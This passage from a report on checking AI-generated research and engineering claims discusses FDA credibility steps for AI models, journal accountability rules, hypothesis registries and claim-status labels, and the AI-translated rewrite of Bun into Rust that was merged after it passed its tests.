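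The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering combining the two approaches for medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency's August 2026 discussion paper suggests evaluating such devices somewhat as medical authorities evaluate doctors, on their clinical knowledge, safety and communication. Developers would then have to confirm the results under clinical conditions. This second stage seems necessary because, unlike a doctor, a model that passes an examination has not spent years treating patients under supervision, and it may fail in ways that no doctor would.

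### Who answers for a published claim

Journals have mostly dealt with AI by deciding who is responsible. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, said in 2023 that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Under its recommendations, the people who submit a paper are responsible for everything in it, including AI-generated material, which they should review carefully because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong. *Nature* gave a similar reason that year for not accepting language models as authors. The European Commission, a major research funder, advised researchers in 2024 that they are accountable for the integrity of content that AI tools generate for them.

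Rules like these require review but not an experiment. An author could comply by reading the model's explanation of the slow ions closely and finding nothing wrong with it, even if nobody had made a sample without the impurity.

Mo starts from the same principle, that "AI may contribute, but humans remain accountable". Under Mo's proposal, papers would state which parts of the work AI contributed to, such as the hypothesis or the data analysis, and name the person who verified each part. Readers of the chemist's paper would then know whether anyone had checked the claim about the impurity, and whom to ask about it. Papers would also give the model's version, instructions and settings, because companies can change a model without telling its users.

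### Registries, records and labels

Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry in which AI scientists would have to enter each hypothesis before starting a simulation or an automated laboratory test. Outside clinical trials, researchers have been slow to adopt registration because it adds work. But an agent could register hypotheses automatically, so leaving one out would have to be deliberate. The registry would also preserve failed hypotheses, which developers could use to train later systems.

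Readers could use the registry to find out how many attempts were made to get a reported success. Suppose an agent tests 200 hypotheses about electrolytes and reports one of them with a p-value of 0.01. Even if all 200 were false, about two would have p-values that low by chance, so the result is less convincing than it would be from a single test. To keep the risk of any false positive among the 200 below 5%, the agent would need a p-value below 0.00025 (0.05 ÷ 200).

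Bisht and colleagues concede that it would be hard to get researchers to agree on a central registry and comply with its rules. A dishonest researcher could also run the tests in private and register only the claims that passed. The registry should require each entry to state the size of the expected effect and the planned analysis, so that the claim is specific enough to be proven wrong. Companies may not want competitors to see their ideas, but a registry could keep entries sealed for a few years and publish only their number and dates during that time.

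Registration covers the plan. Mo also wants a record of the work, with software saving every prompt, output and decision as an agent works and linking each conclusion to the analyses and data behind it. If the chemist later found that the conductivity meter was faulty, the system would flag every conclusion that depended on its readings. Automatic checks would cover the whole record, and people would review a random sample, anything the checks had flagged, and all high-stakes claims. Programs for tracking machine-learning experiments already do some of this, but Mo says no major journal requires authors to submit such records.

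Random samples reveal frequent errors more reliably than rare ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and a reviewer reads 50 of them. If 1% of the steps are faulty, the reviewer has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. If only one step is faulty, the chance is 0.5%, even if the whole conclusion depends on that step. A reviewer who starts from the conclusion and follows the links back has a much better chance of finding the faulty step.

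Mo acknowledges that such records would take up storage, could expose private data and might discourage researchers from trying out unfinished ideas. They could also shut out poorly funded groups, so Mo suggests subsidies and gradual adoption. Mo doubts that AI reviewers could relieve human ones, because someone would have to verify the AI reviewers too, and the chain of checks would end only with human judgement. This seems too pessimistic, since a proof checker or a measurement can also end the chain.

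Most readers will never open the record, but they still need to know how far anyone has tested a claim. Yang and colleagues propose that research systems attach an explicit status to each claim. Applied to the chemist's claim that the impurity blocks the ions, their categories might work like this:

| Status | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Speculative | The model has proposed the explanation |
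| Supported by observation | Among existing samples, those with more impurity conduct worse |
| Survived a limited intervention | Conductivity rose when the chemist removed the impurity, but not in the heated control |
| Independently replicated | Another laboratory made its own samples and got the same result |

Yang and colleagues also define a status for claims that hold only within a stated range, which could be combined with any of the other statuses. The chemist's claim might be replicated for sulfide electrolytes at room temperature and speculative for everything else. They add that the evidence required should depend on what people intend to do with a claim. A system can keep a speculative idea in its memory, but an idea that would change laboratory practice needs stronger and more independent tests.

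A journalist or another model may repeat a claim without the label that gives its status. Authors can reduce this risk by stating the limits in the claim itself, for example by writing that removing the impurity raised conductivity "in six sulfide samples at 25 °C".

### Announcing a claim before testing it

Some claims reach the public while still speculative, and there are good reasons to allow this. A theorist may have no laboratory, and others cannot test an idea they have not heard of. In an epidemic, early publication could let several groups test a proposed drug at the same time instead of waiting for one to finish. Outsiders may also spot a mistake before the claimant spends money on an experiment.

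The main argument against announcing claims early is that people act on them, as investors did when Anthropic announced its enzyme system. A later correction may not reach everyone who relied on the first report.

Publishing an untested claim can also waste other laboratories' time. Suppose the chemist announces a claim that is 10% likely to be true, and 20 laboratories each spend a week testing it, for a total of 20 weeks of work. If the chemist first spends a week testing each such claim, with the usual 80% power and 5% false-positive rate, only 12.5% of them will pass. The average work per claim, including the chemist's week, then falls to 3.5 weeks (1 + 0.125 × 20). However, the other laboratories hear of the successful claims a week later, and the chemist wrongly drops a fifth of the true ones.

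A claimant who can run a quick test should usually do so before announcing the claim. A claimant who cannot run one could publish the claim as a request for a test and state which result would refute it. Warnings are different because waiting can be dangerous. If a model found signs that a battery already on sale could catch fire, the manufacturer should tell customers before confirming the fault.

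### Verification and validation in engineering

A design can meet every written requirement and still fail its users, so engineers distinguish verification from validation. *Verification*, a term this report has used more broadly so far, here means checking that a product meets its specification. *Validation* means checking that the product does its job in real conditions.

Suppose the specification for the chemist's electrolyte requires a conductivity of at least 1 millisiemens per centimetre at 25 °C, and a laboratory measures 1.2. The electrolyte has passed verification. If a car with the new battery then barely moves at −20 °C, the battery fails validation, because the specification had no requirement for cold weather.

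An AI system that searches for designs can widen this gap. If it is scored on conductivity but not strength, it may choose an electrolyte that conducts very well but cracks when the car hits a pothole. Adding strength to the specification would solve that problem, but engineers cannot list every requirement in advance, so they also have to try the battery in cars.

### The FDA's steps for trusting a model

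Regulators face a similar problem when a drug company relies on an AI model's output instead of a direct measurement. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) sets out seven steps for deciding whether a model is credible enough for a particular use. The agency based the main ideas of the first three steps on an engineering standard for verifying and validating computer models of medical devices, and it illustrates these steps with two hypothetical drugs.

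1. **Define the question.** Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials all spent 24 hours in hospital after taking it. The company now wants to know which participants have a low risk and can go home. The maker of Drug B, an injection, wants to know whether each vial contains the right volume.
2. **Define the context of use.** This means the model's exact role and any other evidence that people will use with it. For Drug A, the model alone would decide who goes home. For Drug B, a model would examine images of every vial, but staff would also measure the volume in a sample from each batch.
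3. **Assess the model risk.** The risk depends on the model's influence compared with other evidence, and on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Both are high for Drug A, so the risk is high. For Drug B, a wrong decision could also do serious harm, but the model has little influence because of the batch samples, so the risk is medium.
4. **Plan how to establish credibility.** The company describes the model, its training and its data, and plans a test on independent data, such as data from a different clinical trial. If a person will work with the model, the test should measure how well the two perform together. Riskier uses need stricter criteria.
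5. **Carry out the plan.** The agency recommends discussing it with its staff beforehand.
6. **Document the results.** The report includes any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate.** If it is not, the company can rely more on other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add training data or safeguards, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the use.

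Suppose the model for Drug A classifies 300 participants in the test data as low-risk, and none of them had the reaction. As with the 300 battery prototypes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which may be too high for a life-threatening reaction that begins at home. The company could collect data on thousands more participants, or it could reduce the model's influence by having a doctor examine each participant before discharge. But the examinations help only if doctors sometimes overrule the model, and a test of doctor and model together should reveal whether they do.

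A model that passes may not stay reliable. If Drug B's manufacturer switches to darker glass, for example, the images will no longer resemble those in the training data. The FDA therefore recommends that companies keep monitoring a model's performance and retest the model after changes that could affect it.

The draft does not cover drug discovery. If an AI system suggests a drug, as Robin suggested ripasudil, the company still has to show in clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective, just as it would if a person had suggested it. The extra questions about the model apply only when its output is part of the evidence.

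The guidance would not be binding even once final. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called it a draft in mid-2026, and Drug Discovery News listed it as awaiting finalization. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, said it was unclear who now led AI work across the agency. In November the FDA (2026) described a regulatory framework for AI as a key priority.

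Existing manufacturing rules apply to AI. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) discusses a warning letter that the FDA sent in April to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. In the letter, the FDA says that any output of an AI agent "must be reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the company's quality unit, but does not specify how much review is enough. The article suggests that companies might review less as a tool proves more reliable, but warns that employees who could be held responsible have little reason to cut back. The draft's risk assessment offers a way to decide how much review is needed, since an error in a production record can do more harm than one in a meeting summary.

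The agency is also becoming more open to computer predictions as evidence. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes a rule from September that replaces many references to animal studies with a broader term that includes computer modelling. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections lead the agency to withdraw it. Separate draft guidance says that a method without formal validation can still help answer a specific safety question alongside other evidence, though acceptance in one case is not general approval.

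### Code accepted on its tests

In May 2026 an engineer accepted about a million lines of AI-written code into Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, mainly because the code had passed Bun's tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how this happened. Sumner, who created Bun, works at Anthropic, which owns it. The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes. Up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once, translated Bun into Rust in 11 days.

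Sumner read a lot of the code but could not check all of it by hand. Bun's existing tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could also run on the new version. On one operating system, the test suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Other copies of Claude also reviewed each change, with instructions to assume it was wrong, much as Fa and Culjak recommend for scientific claims. In one case they found code that had compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

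Sumner merged the Rust code into the main version of Bun once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. But Sumner was not yet confident enough to release it to users. This caution was justified, because the rewrite had introduced 19 known regressions, meaning faults that the old version did not have. The team has since fixed them all. Two of them show how a fault can get past so many tests:

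- One line of the old code checked a value and also carried out a step that the program needed. The equivalent line in Rust disappears from the version that users receive, so the step disappeared too. The version that programmers use for debugging still worked.
- Claude left a temporary number in place of a calculated one. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

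The tests covered only the situations somebody had thought to include. They had also missed faults in the old version, since Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release.

After the merge, the team looked for faults that the tests might have missed. It ran 11 rounds of AI security review and started fuzzing, feeding the program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any made it fail. About 100 billion runs of the parts of Bun that read code and data files led to around 15 proposed fixes. In June, Anthropic began shipping the new version inside its coding tool, Claude Code, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. In engineering terms, this everyday use was starting to validate code that the tests had already verified.

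A translated program is unusually easy to test, because the old version shows what the new one should do. Software to control the chemist's battery would have no old version, so someone would have to write the tests from a description of how the battery should behave. If one model wrote both the software and the tests, it could misunderstand the description the same way both times. Every test would then pass, and the mistake might go unnoticed until someone connected the software to a real battery.
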